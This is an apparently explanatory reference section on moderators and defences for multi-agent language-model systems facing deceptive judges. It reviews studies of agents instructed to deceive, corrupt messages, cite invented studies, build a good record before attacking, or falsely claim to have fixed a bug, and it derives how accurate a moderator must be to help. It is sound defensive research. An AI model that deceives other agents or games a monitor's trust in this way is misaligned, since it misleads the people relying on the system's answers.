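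The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns from the rewards they earn. The moderator earned one reward for using the correct format and another for giving the right final answer. It earned a third for stopping the debate when at least one debater had the right answer, or for continuing it when neither did. The training debates covered 500 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 500 from MMLU. The debaters received no training, and the moderator had no access to correct answers after training.

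The table shows accuracy (%) with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, in every role. AMC and MATH500 contain competition-style maths problems, and StrategyQA contains questions that require several reasoning steps not stated in the question.

| Benchmark | One model, reasoning step by step | Debate with a prompted judge | Debate with the untrained moderator | Debate with the trained moderator |
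|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.4 | 80.0 | 79.8 | 83.8 |
| AMC | 16.9 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 27.7 |
| MATH500 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 | 35.8 |
| StrategyQA | 67.4 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| MMLU | 62.6 | 62.0 | 61.6 | 67.2 |

Training helped, since the untrained moderator had the same task and did worse on every benchmark. Some of the margins are tiny, though. The trained moderator's lead over a single model on GSM8K is two questions out of 500, and AMC has only 83 questions. The trained moderator also used far more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than a single model. On MMLU it used about 4,000 per question, compared with 485 for a single model and about 11,000 for debate with a prompted judge.

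The trained moderator did not always do best. With Qwen2.5 7B in every role, the untrained moderator scored slightly higher on MMLU (70.6% against 69.8%). When a smaller Llama model moderated the 8B debaters, a prompted judge scored higher than the trained moderator on AMC (26.5% against 22.9%) and MATH500 (29.6% against 28.0%).

The errors most relevant to misleading critiques are those where a debater gave the right answer but the moderator chose a wrong one. With Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, training the moderator reduced these errors from 77 to 15 out of 500 questions. The trained moderator also tended to end debates sooner, and the right answer had come up in only 351 debates by then, compared with 385 before training. It therefore made 62 fewer of these errors but had 34 fewer chances to choose correctly, a net gain of 28 correct answers that raised accuracy from 61.6% to 67.2%.

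Part of the benefit of training the moderator came from better decisions about when to end the debate. In one example, both debaters began with the correct option, "friendship", but the untrained moderator let them continue. One debater then argued by elimination for "luxury", and the moderator chose that. The trained moderator stopped the debate early and kept "friendship". When Hu and colleagues fixed the debate at three rounds and used the trained moderator only to pick the answer, its MMLU score fell from 67.2% to 63.6%.

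Early stopping could protect a generator whose first answer is correct if the moderator recognises that the answer is correct before the judge's critique takes effect. But the moderator learned from debates between honest models which responses to believe. A deceptive judge would try to make its wrong answer resemble the correct ones in those debates, and Hu and colleagues did not test that.

### Fixing the facts before anyone argues

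*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* proposes an untested design for scoring code that gives the moderator a record of facts neither side wrote. An examiner first lists what the code does, such as which resources it acquires and whether it releases them, without commenting on quality. An advocate then argues for the highest score the record supports, and a challenger argues the opposite case. The adjudicator, acting as moderator, checks the challenger's findings against the record and writes its reasons before giving the scores.

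Some findings carry a mandatory penalty. If the adjudicator confirms a critical resource leak, the robustness score cannot exceed 2 out of 5, however well the advocate argues. This penalty is meant to counter lenient scoring. In one case from the same work, a judge rated a service that never released its memory 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert rated it 1.

A feedback loop with a hostile judge has the opposite problem. The judge takes the challenger's place, and a mandatory penalty increases the damage from any false finding the adjudicator accepts. The defence then depends on the examiner's record, which the examiner should complete before reading the critique. A good record would settle the dispute over gold because it would include the correct symbol, Au. It would help less with the petroleum question, where the facts on both sides are true and the adjudicator would still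 have to decide which of them answers the question.

Only one element of the design, asking for reasons before scores, has any measured support. In a separate test, a single judge scored 54 collections of code, and this change raised its exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. However, the judge's original prompt had reached 46.3% before a series of unsuccessful revisions, so the gain over that prompt was only 5.6 percentage points. A model calibrated against human scores had also supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores. Two of the unsuccessful revisions added score caps to the judge's instructions, and neither raised agreement above the original level. That is a poor sign for the mandatory penalties, although the proposal assigns them to a separate role.

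### The missing test against a deceptive judge

A limited search found no published experiment that places a moderator between a generator and a judge instructed to deceive the generator. The original study by Ming and colleagues, from June 2025, has deceptive judges but no moderator. The case for a ruling moderator therefore rests on honest disputes, in which a bad critique is accidental rather than designed to win.

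Letting the judge contest a moderator's rulings may be risky, though the evidence is indirect. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), agents made decisions in simulated Reddit and shopping tasks. When an agent had decided correctly, the researchers added a deceptive appeal, such as a guilty user's claim that a ban was unlawful. When it had decided wrongly, they added a helpful appeal with evidence for the right decision. The agents were easily swayed by the deceptive appeals but resisted the helpful ones. A moderator with the same tendency could be talked out of correct rulings, so a safer procedure would make each ruling final unless new evidence appears.

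Researchers could test this directly by reusing the questions, generators and judges from Ming and colleagues and sending each critique through a moderator first. The malicious judge alone would not be enough, because it criticises only correct answers, so a moderator that blocked every critique unread would defeat it completely. Including the hypercritical judge would reveal the flaw in that strategy, because some of that judge's objections prompt corrections that blocking would prevent.

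The test would also have to record each ruling alongside the final score, to avoid the ambiguity in the Spanish exam results. Finally, it would need a comparison in which the moderator model answers the questions itself, because a moderator that is better than the generator at the task could raise the score by knowing the answers, even if it were no better at telling a sound critique from a misleading one.

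## How accurate a moderator must be to help

No one has yet tested a moderator against a deceptive judge, but the rates that Ming and colleagues measured can be used to estimate how accurate the moderator would have to be. The model below is this reference's own calculation from those rates, not an experimental result.

### Accuracy with and without a moderator

Let p be the share of questions that the generator first answers correctly. Under a hypercritical judge, the generator abandons a share s of its correct answers and corrects a share r of its wrong ones, so its accuracy after one critique is

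p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r

When GPT-4o answers ARC-Challenge questions and faces a judge that invents studies, p = 0.965, s = 0.455 and r = 0.583. The formula gives an accuracy of 54.6%, the same as the measured figure. Across the 40 combinations of model, benchmark and judge style, the formula is within one percentage point of the measured accuracy in 37 and within three points in the rest.

This check may be weaker than it looks. The values of s come from the results for malicious judges. If the researchers ran the malicious and hypercritical judges separately, the match shows that generators give way to both about equally. If they calculated both scores from the same critiques, the match follows from arithmetic alone.

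A moderator adds two more rates. The catch rate, b, is the share of misleading critiques that it stops, counting only those that would have made the generator abandon a correct answer. The false-block rate, f, is the share of useful critiques that it wrongly stops, where a useful critique is one that would have led to a correction. If the generator keeps its first answer whenever the moderator blocks a critique, accuracy becomes

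p(1 − s(1 − b)) + (1 − p)r(1 − f)

With b = 0.7 and f = 0.2, GPT-4o's accuracy rises from 54.6% to about 85%. But GPT-4o scored 96.5% with no judge, so removing the judge would work better than adding this moderator. The formula also overestimates accuracy for any system in which the generator reads the critique before the moderator rules on it, because a block may then come too late to protect the first answer.

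### The break-even point

The loop beats the generator working alone only if it corrects more answers than it spoils:

(1 − p)r(1 − f) > ps(1 − b)

For GPT-4o, even a moderator that never blocks a useful critique (f = 0) needs a catch rate above about 95% to help. For o3-mini on GPQA Diamond with the persuasive judge, where p = 0.70, s = 0.293 and r = 0.492, such a moderator needs only about 28%. The moderator that left GPT-4o's accuracy 11.5 points lower than with no judge would raise o3-mini's from 70% to about 76%.

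The table applies the condition to six of the measured cases, with all figures in per cent.

| Generator and benchmark | Judge | p | s | r | Catch rate needed if f = 0 | Catch rate needed if f = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ARC-Challenge | Strategic | 96.5 | 45.5 | 58.3 | 95 | 96 |
| o4-mini, ARC-Challenge | Persuasive | 97.6 | 7.3 | 31.3 | 89 | 92 |
| GPT-4o, WinoGrande | Persuasive | 87.1 | 53.6 | 77.6 | 79 | 83 |
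| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | Strategic | 34.4 | 36.0 | 3.6 | 81 | 85 |
| o3-mini, GPQA Diamond | Persuasive | 70.0 | 29.3 | 49.2 | 28 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 12B, GPQA Diamond | Persuasive | 32.6 | 39.0 | 25.5 | 0 | 0 |

Rearranging the condition separates the moderator's accuracy from the difficulty of its job:

(1 − f) / (1 − b) > ps / ((1 − p)r)

The right side is the number of correct answers that the unmoderated loop makes wrong for each wrong answer it corrects, about 21.5 in the GPT-4o case and 1.4 in the o3-mini case. The left side is how many times more likely a useful critique is to get past the moderator than a harmful one. With b = 0.7 and f = 0.2 it equals 2.7, which is enough for o3-mini but far too low for GPT-4o. If the moderator blocks critiques at random, the left side is 1. Such a moderator reduces gains and losses by the same proportion, so it cannot turn a net loss into a net gain.

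*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives a similar ratio for a verifier that accepts or rejects answers. The ratio is the verifier's acceptance rate for correct answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones, and multiplying the original odds of a correct answer by it gives the odds that an accepted answer is correct. Any ratio above 1 helps, because the system generates another answer after each rejection and a mistaken rejection mostly just adds time. According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), accuracy with unlimited retries approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct. The limit is lower for a moderator that only restores the first answer. Even a perfect one cannot raise accuracy above p + (1 − p)r, which is 98.5% for GPT-4o and about 85% for o3-mini in these two cases.

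Whether a moderator beats the unmoderated loop is a separate question. It does if psb > (1 − p)rf. Almost any moderator would meet this condition in the GPT-4o case. Gemma's loop on GPQA Diamond already gains accuracy without a moderator, so adding one helps only if its catch rate is at least 1.35 times its false-block rate.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, made both comparisons for open-weight models that revise their own answers. A trained gate used features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to allow or block a revision. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.8% at first, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% with the gate. On a causal reasoning benchmark, revision raised Qwen3-Coder 30B from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate it stayed at 56.1%, so false blocks can cancel a large gain. Zhang treats the gate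 results as exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every gate was tested on new questions.

### Why easy tasks demand more

On an easy task, nearly all of a hypercritical judge's objections are to correct answers. GPT-4o answers 965 of 1,000 ARC-Challenge questions correctly and gets only 35 wrong. Even if the critiques led it to fix all 35, the moderator would need a catch rate of 92% to break even.

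This happens because the break-even condition multiplies the switch rate by p / (1 − p). Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for a single model call that may revise an answer, and notes that this factor rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, therefore, even correcting every wrong answer would not make up for losing more than about one correct answer in 19.

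Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, used an equivalent accuracy formula to study models that reconsidered their own answers. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B changed 8.3% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 45% of its errors, which raised its accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo changed only 3.2% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 24% of its errors, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Its accuracy would not have risen even if it had corrected 45% of its errors, as Llama did.

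The same effect appears when a database does the checking. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, built a verifier that looks up a model's claims and supplies the right value when a claim fails. They used their version of the formula to predict that errors in molecular formulas would fall from 22% to 4.5%, and the observed rate was about 4%. On physical constants, where the strongest models already made almost no errors, the checks did slightly more harm than good.

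A hard task lowers the accuracy a moderator needs only when the generator can find the right answer after its wrong answer is challenged. GPT-4o answered only 34.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, yet a moderator would still need a catch rate of at least 81%. The strategic judge's objections led GPT-4o to correct just 3.6% of its wrong answers, probably because reconsidering an answer rarely supplies a fact the model never learned.

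The calculation also treats b as fixed, but a real moderator will probably catch more bad critiques on questions it can answer itself. A 95% catch rate on school science may therefore be easier to reach than it looks from the percentages alone.

### When only some judges are hostile

Because a malicious judge criticises only correct answers, the recovery term disappears, leaving an accuracy of p(1 − s(1 − b)), which cannot exceed p. Even a perfect moderator only restores the accuracy the system would have had without a judge. The false-block rate doesn't matter because there are no useful critiques to block.

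A system that uses many judges may have only a few hostile ones. Suppose a fraction h of reviews come from malicious judges and the rest from honest judges that never spoil a correct answer. If g is the share of wrong answers that the honest judges get corrected, the loop beats the generator alone when

(1 − h)(1 − p)g(1 − f) > hps(1 − b)

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) provides values for an honest judge. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems on its own. Feedback from gpt-oss-20b, a reviewer from another model family, led it to correct 12 of its 48 wrong answers and did not make any of its correct answers wrong. The table combines these figures with the 29.3% switch rate that the persuasive judge caused in o3-mini. That rate comes from a different model and different questions, so the results are only illustrative.

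| Share of judges that are hostile | Accuracy without a moderator | Accuracy with a moderator (b = 0.7, f = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| 5% | 62.6% | 60.9% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 58.8% |
| 50% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| 100% | 36.8% | 47.4% |

Without a moderator, the loop beats the generator alone until about 44% of judges are hostile. The moderator raises that limit to 68%. But when fewer than about 18% are hostile, the moderator lowers accuracy, because the useful corrections it blocks outnumber the losses it prevents. A developer who expects attacks to be rare should therefore worry more about false blocks than about missed attacks.

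On an easy task, a small share of hostile judges is enough to cancel the benefit of feedback. If honest judges got 58.3% of GPT-4o's ARC-Challenge errors corrected and did no damage, the benefit would disappear once 4.4% of judges were hostile. The same moderator would raise that limit only to 11%.

These thresholds assume that losing a correct answer is as bad as missing a correction. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* includes a formula for mixtures of valid and mistaken feedback that weights the two errors separately. If losing a correct answer is twice as bad as missing a correction, the catch rate needed in the o3-mini case rises from 28% to 64%.

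### Errors the moderator shares with the generator

The catch rate leaves out critiques that the generator would have ignored anyway, and Tanveer's results show why. When Flash-Lite reviewed its own work, it wrongly rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers. It then ignored 15 of those rejections and changed the other three answers to wrong ones. A moderator that stopped only the 15 ignored rejections would have blocked 83% of the misleading critiques but prevented no damage, so its catch rate would be zero.

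A moderator that finds the same critiques convincing as the generator does will have a milder version of this problem. In the GPT-4o case, the generator resists 54.5% of misleading critiques and gives in to 45.5%. Suppose a moderator stops 80% of all misleading critiques, including 95% of those that the generator would have resisted. Its catch rate then follows from

0.455b + 0.545 × 0.95 = 0.80

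so b is only 62%. The loop loses 16.7 points' worth of correct answers, instead of the 8.8 points that a true catch rate of 80% would allow. Anyone who tests a moderator on a general collection of bad critiques could overestimate its protection in this way.

Adding moderators helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If four moderators each caught 70% of harmful critiques independently, and any one of them could block a critique, only 0.8% would get through, which would clear the 95% threshold for GPT-4o. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) shows that when checks share blind spots, a critique that gets past the first moderator is more likely than average to fool the next. With the moderate correlation in Han's main example (0.3 between two verdicts on the same error), 6.6% of harmful critiques would get past all four moderators. Together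 they would catch 93.4%, which is below the threshold.

In a simulation from *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), four verifiers with separate blind spots reduced the rate of missed errors only from 76% to 40%, because they also made occasional mistakes outside those blind spots. Extra moderators also block more useful critiques. If each moderator independently blocked 20% of useful critiques, four together would block 59%.

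### Repeated critiques

A persistent judge has several chances to get a misleading critique past the moderator. If the moderator catches 90% of such critiques and its rulings are independent, the chance that at least one of four gets through is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Keeping that chance below 10% would require a catch rate of about 97.4% in each round.

Rulings are often correlated here too, but this time the correlation helps the defence. A judge that repeats the same argument will usually get the same ruling. If the rulings were always identical, the chance would stay at 10%, and with Han's correlation of 0.3 it would be about 24%. If the judge learned from each ruling and changed its argument, the chance could exceed 34%.

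A critique that gets past the moderator doesn't settle the final answer, because a later critique may prompt a correction. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models this by reapplying the accuracy formula after every round with constant rates. Under this model, GPT-4o with a moderator at b = 0.7 and f = 0.2 would fall from 96.5% to 85% after one round and 78% after four. However, constant rates describe GPT-4o poorly under repeated hypercritical feedback, since many of its answers alternated between right and wrong. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* likewise treats such long-run predictions as extrapolations that hold only if the rates stay fixed.

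### Measuring the rates in the system itself

The switch and recovery rates depend on the whole setup, so a developer can't safely copy them from another system. Reitich gave one small model's worked solutions to another, which then solved the same arithmetic problems again. Mistral's solutions led Llama 3.2 to change 114 of its 419 correct answers to wrong ones and fix 32 of its 81 wrong answers. With the roles reversed, Mistral lost 10 of its 173 correct answers and fixed 263 of its 327 wrong ones. The mix of questions also matters, because averages across easy and hard problems predicted poorly when the proportions changed.

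Newer generators may have very different switch rates from the models tested in 2025. In *Thinking-in-Bets*, Gemini 4.0 Argon abandoned 7.5% of its correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam after mistaken criticism, about a tenth of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate.

Adding a moderator could also raise the switch rate if the generator treats critiques that pass the moderator as more reliable. If the switch rate rose from 45.5% to 60% in the GPT-4o case, accuracy with the same moderator would be 81% instead of 85%. Developers should therefore measure the switch rate with the moderator in place, recording whether each answer was correct before and after the critique.

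## Moderators that correct or weight messages

The break-even calculation covers moderators that either block a critique or pass it on unchanged. Other moderators rewrite a faulty message, give it less weight because of its sender's record, or merge it with other messages into one answer. These designs can save the useful part of a bad message, but a moderator that rewrites messages may also introduce an error into a sound one.

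Experiments on these designs include agents instructed to deceive, unlike the tests of ruling moderators. But most of these agents propose wrong answers of their own, and only a few attack another agent's answer.

### An extra agent that rewrites faulty messages

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how well teams of language models cope when one member makes mistakes. They used six existing systems of two to five agents. MetaGPT and Self-collaboration are linear, with work passing one way from role to role. Camel and SPP are flat, with agents talking as equals. AgentVerse and the debate system of Liang and colleagues are hierarchical, with one agent above others that discuss the task.

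The tasks were the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, 50 counter-intuitive arithmetic questions, 100 sentences to translate from Chinese, and 80 comparisons of chatbot answers. Self-collaboration and SPP attempted only the programming problems.

The researchers introduced faults in two ways. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that it keeps doing its job but adds hard-to-notice errors. AutoInject corrupts an agent's messages on their way to the other agents, without changing the agent itself. By default, it alters every message, replacing a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. In the main experiments, the faulty agent was one that did the work, such as the coder, and its teammates did not know about the fault.

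The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message. Its prompt assigns it the role of a police officer, states that "vicious agents" may be taking part, and includes the chat history and the latest response. If the Inspector finds deliberate errors, it rewrites the response. Otherwise it replies "safe" and the message goes through. The Challenger is a passage added to each existing agent's instructions that tells the agent to check incoming messages for deliberate errors before starting its own task.

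The table shows the share of programming problems (%) that Self-collaboration solved with GPT-3.5.

| Fault | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten instructions (AutoTransform) | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Corrupted messages (AutoInject) | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Huang and colleagues' main result is that the two defences together recover up to 96.4% of the lost performance. That figure is the best case in the table, calculated as (75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3). Against corrupted messages, the two together recover 93% of the loss and the Inspector alone recovers 76%.

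These effects are still large, and the Inspector cannot have achieved them just by solving the problems from scratch, since a single GPT-3.5 agent solved only 58.4%. It also did little net harm when there were no faults. On Camel, it lowered the score from 62.2% to 61.0%, a difference of two problems.

A bug in a program is easier to detect than a misleading critique, however, because an Inspector can find it by reading the code carefully. When a judge cites an invented study, the message itself may contain no visible flaw, so the moderator has to know the truth or look it up.

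### Which faults did the most damage

Hierarchical systems lost the least, an average of 5.5 points across both kinds of fault and across GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, compared with 10.5 for flat systems and 23.7 for linear ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the agent at the top, which sees several answers to the same sub-task and can pick the best. In the debate system that agent is a moderator, so the result is some evidence that moderators help.

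But the six systems also differ in their prompts and roles. In a more controlled comparison, the researchers built two teams of four agents, one with a leader and one in which all the agents talked to each other. The team with a leader lost 6 to 8 points on the arithmetic questions, and the other lost 8 to 12. With 50 questions, the gap between the teams is only one or two answers.

One attack worked on all six systems. In the published example, a function should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, but it returns "false" when the balance does. One agent points out the bug. The faulty agent sends back the same line with a comment claiming to have corrected it, and the first agent approves the code, giving up a correct objection because of an unsupported claim. An Inspector also reads that comment, so it could be misled in the same way.

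Faults in more senior roles seem to do more harm. Camel solved 25.3% of the programming problems when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3% when the assistant was. MetaGPT solved 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty engineer. Huang and colleagues describe all four scores as results of rewritten instructions, but the two for junior roles match those they report elsewhere for corrupted messages. The comparison may therefore mix two kinds of fault.

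A test with two faulty agents avoids that problem. AgentVerse answered 28% of the arithmetic questions correctly without faults and 20% with corrupted messages from its solver. Also corrupting the critic's messages lowered the score to 14%, and corrupting the planner's instead of the critic's lowered it to 12%. With rewritten instructions, AgentVerse missed one more question when the critic was also faulty and seven more when the planner was.

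The critic is the closest role here to the judge in a feedback loop, but the Inspector's results come from GPT-3.5 teams with a faulty worker. Later checks with Llama 3.1 70B and o1-mini again favoured hierarchical systems, but this does not show whether an Inspector would catch a deceiver when both run on newer models.

### The Inspector against persuasive agents

*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the Inspector in a harder setting, where some agents were told to persuade the others of a wrong answer and the whole group exchanged messages for three rounds. The Inspector ran on GPT-4o in every test, and the other agents ran on either GPT-4o mini or the larger open-weight model Qwen3 235B. CSQA is a set of multiple-choice questions that test common sense. The table shows the accuracy (%) of the final majority vote.

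| Benchmark | Agents | No defence | Challenger | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | GPT-4o mini | 41.7 | 51.7 | 73.1 |
| CSQA | Qwen3 235B | 16.7 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o mini | 60.0 | 50.0 | 62.7 |
| MMLU | Qwen3 235B | 38.3 | 35.0 | 44.0 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o mini | 81.7 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 235B | 90.0 | 84.7 | 82.1 |

The Inspector made a large difference in one of the six cases. It gained between 2 and 6 points in four others. With Qwen3 on GSM8K it lost 8 points, possibly because GPT-4o was correcting a model at least as good at mathematics. The Challenger did worse than no defence in all four of the MMLU and GSM8K cases, and by at least 5 points in three of them.

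The Inspector also increased the amount of text that the team's models read by 227% and the amount they wrote by 75%.

Zhou and colleagues propose a more selective method, in which a trained detector separates attackers from "infected" agents, honest ones that an attacker has already persuaded. The system replaces each attacker with a copy of an honest agent, and GPT-4o rewrites the infected agents' replies. This raised accuracy on CSQA to 76.7% with GPT-4o mini and 86.7% with Qwen3. However, the rewriting prompt also includes an instruction to give the correct answer, so some of the gain may come from GPT-4o answering the questions itself.

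Removing a suspect agent is simpler than correcting it, but it can break a team whose members have different jobs. In *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), five specialised agents answered questions that require several documents, and their task completion fell from 0.96 to 0.68 under one defence that isolates suspects. The defence in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) corrects messages during the discussion and also excludes identified attackers from the final vote.

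At the other extreme, the "Guardian Agent" in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) ends the whole episode when it detects an attack. Correction is less necessary in a loop with one generator and one judge, because the generator still has its first answer if the moderator removes the judge.

### Weighting agents by their record

A moderator can also judge a message by how its sender has performed before. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a credibility score between 0 and 1 and update it after every question:

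1. Every agent starts with the same score, such as 0.5.
2. The agents answer a question, exchange messages and may revise their answers.
3. A coordinator, itself a language model, receives the answers and the scores and writes the team's answer. Without a language model, a program can average numerical representations of the answers, weighted by credibility, and pick the answer nearest the average.
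4. A judge model gives the team's answer a reward, R, between −1 and 1.
5. The judge reads the messages and estimates each agent's contribution, c, to the result.
6. The system multiplies each agent's credibility by (1 + ηcR), where η sets how fast scores change.

When the agents do not communicate, the system can calculate c using the Shapley value instead of the judge's estimate. The Shapley value averages how much the reward changes when an agent's answer is added to each possible group of the other agents' answers. This calculation quickly becomes impractical as teams grow.

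The published examples do not quite follow the formula in step 6, which should lower the score of every agent that contributed to a wrong answer. In the examples, which have five agents, those that contributed a fifth of a wrong answer kept their scores, and those that contributed less gained. The numbers fit a version that subtracts the equal share, 0.2, from c and sets η to about 0.1. At that rate, an agent responsible for 40% of a wrong answer loses 2% of its credibility, and it would take about 34 such answers to halve its score.

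The main experiments used two honest agents and three told to insert subtle errors. The agents were small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B), and GPT-4o mini was the judge. Most gains over the same coordinator without scores were between 5 and 26 points. With Qwen, for instance, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65% to 75.5%. One setting gained 51 points and another lost 7.

These gains show that a record can help even when adversaries outnumber honest agents, but the adversaries were not very effective. On GSM8K, a simple majority vote did better than credibility scoring. Ebrahimi and colleagues observed that honest agents sometimes persuaded adversaries to adopt the correct answer. On mathematics and statistics questions from MMLU, where guessing among four options would score 25%, credibility scoring kept accuracy within two points of 31% whether one or four of the five agents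 were adversaries.

The method depends heavily on the judge. When Llama 3.2 3B replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes returned only two contribution scores for a team of five. On programming tasks, GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that did not work, even though it received a reference solution and tests. On 50 HumanEval problems, the teams with credibility scores solved 12% to 16%, while a single agent had solved 32% before any discussion.

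Even a capable judge can blame the wrong agent. In one published example, the correct option was B and the team answered C. An agent that had argued for C throughout kept its credibility score, which was the highest in the team. Another agent's score fell even though every option recorded for it was B.

The judge also needs a basis for the reward. In a benchmark, it can compare the team's answer with a known solution, but a deployed system is often never told whether its answer was right. A stronger model could judge the answer instead, although Ebrahimi and colleagues note that it might then make more sense to give that model the question directly.

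### Attackers with a good record

A malicious agent can behave well until its messages carry enough weight, then attack. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with ten agents looking for the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents give the correct point, (3, −1), and three attackers give (3, 1). A vote weighted only by past performance chooses the wrong point if the attackers have more total weight than the honest agents. For that to happen, the average attacker must have more than about 2.3 times the weight of the average honest agent.

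MiniRep therefore adjusts each agent's historical weight based on how well its current answer agrees with the others, a small verifier model's assessment of the answer's content, and whether the message shows signs of manipulation. It also caps the combined influence of agents that run on the same model, so that several copies do not count as independent sources.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks on groups of ten agents, three of them malicious. On competition mathematics, MiniRep averaged 62.0% under attack, compared with 54.4% for the best of seven alternatives. On programming its lead was only 0.3 points (78.2% against 77.9%), and without an attack it scored 1.75 points below a plain majority vote. Against attackers that first built a reputation, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of eight programming tests, by 1 to 3 problems out of 100.

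Every method in these tests combined the same stored answers, and the agents did not debate. The results therefore show how to count votes when some agents are hostile, but not whether weighting protects an agent from persuasion.

Collecting ratings from the agents themselves also risks letting dishonest raters discredit honest agents. In simulations from *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), pooled ratings stayed reliable while most raters were honest. As the share of dishonest raters approached half, the system began to condemn nearly all of the honest agents they had slandered.

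*Agent Q-Mix* (2026) replaces explicit scores with a trained policy that chooses which agents communicate. When one of three agents gave deliberately wrong answers, its accuracy on a harder version of MMLU fell from 92.9% to 90.0%, while that of ordinary debate fell by 8.6 points. The percentages fit a sample of 70 questions, which would mean Agent Q-Mix lost two questions and ordinary debate lost six.

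### Merging proposals in a mixture of agents

In a mixture of agents, several models draft answers to the same question. A second layer of models reads the drafts and writes new ones, and a final model, the aggregator, merges these into one answer. The aggregator acts as a moderator because it determines how much each draft contributes to the final answer.

In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested a mixture with three models in each of the first two layers. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 open-ended questions and measures how often a grading model prefers the system's answer to one from GPT-4, adjusted for length. Llama 3.1 70B had a win rate of 38.1% alone and 49.2% as the aggregator of a mixture. When they instructed one model in the second layer to argue for the opposite conclusion, using false evidence if useful, the win rate fell to 37.9%,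 slightly below that of Llama 3.1 70B alone.

The damage was greater on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long passages. The aggregator could not see the passage, and each of the other agents saw only part of it. A Mixtral aggregator scored 92.8% with honest agents and 44.3% with one deceptive agent in the second layer.

That agent was an "opposer", which argues for a wrong option and against the correct one. A "promoter" argues only for the wrong option. The table shows accuracy (%) on QuALITY with Llama 3.1 aggregators of three sizes. Every agent except the aggregator had the full passage.

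| Aggregator | All honest | One promoter | One opposer | Three opposers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 98.2 | 92.4 | 71.8 | 23.0 |
| 70B | 97.4 | 96.4 | 87.8 | 39.2 |
| 405B | 99.0 | 97.6 | 91.8 | 43.0 |

Attacking the correct answer did much more damage than promoting a wrong one, which suggests that aggregators are particularly vulnerable to misleading criticism. A larger aggregator helped against one opposer, but even the largest failed on most questions against three. On AlpacaEval, larger aggregators scored higher overall, but one deceptive agent lowered their scores about as much as it lowered those of the small ones.

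A moderator that checked only the last messages would miss some of the manipulation. When all three first-layer agents were opposers, the 70B aggregator scored 23.2%, even though every draft it read came from an honest agent that knew the correct answer. The honest agents had taken the deceptive drafts into account when writing their own, and so passed the influence on to the aggregator. With the three opposers in the second layer instead, accuracy was 64.2%, because they had read honest drafts first and argued less effectively for the wrong answer. When the researchers made them ignore those drafts, opposers close to the aggregator became more dangerous.

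Wolf and colleagues tried four defences against a single deceptive agent in the second layer, none of which requires knowing the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on QuALITY and win rate on AlpacaEval, both in per cent.

| Defence | What happens to the three final drafts | QuALITY | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The aggregator reads them all | 44 | 37.9 |
| Dropout & Vote | The aggregator answers from different subsets, and the most common answer wins | 61 | – |
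| Dropout & Cluster | The aggregator answers from different subsets, then merges the larger group of similar answers | 80 | 50.1 |
| Cluster & Filter | A program groups the drafts by similarity and drops the smaller group | 82 | 50.2 |
| Cluster & Prompt | The aggregator reads every draft and learns which group each belongs to | 55 | – |

Of the effective defences, Cluster & Filter worked best and used the least compute. Cluster & Prompt grouped the drafts in the same way but left the deceptive one visible, and it recovered far less. Dropout & Vote may have performed poorly because four of the seven possible subsets of three drafts include the deceptive one.

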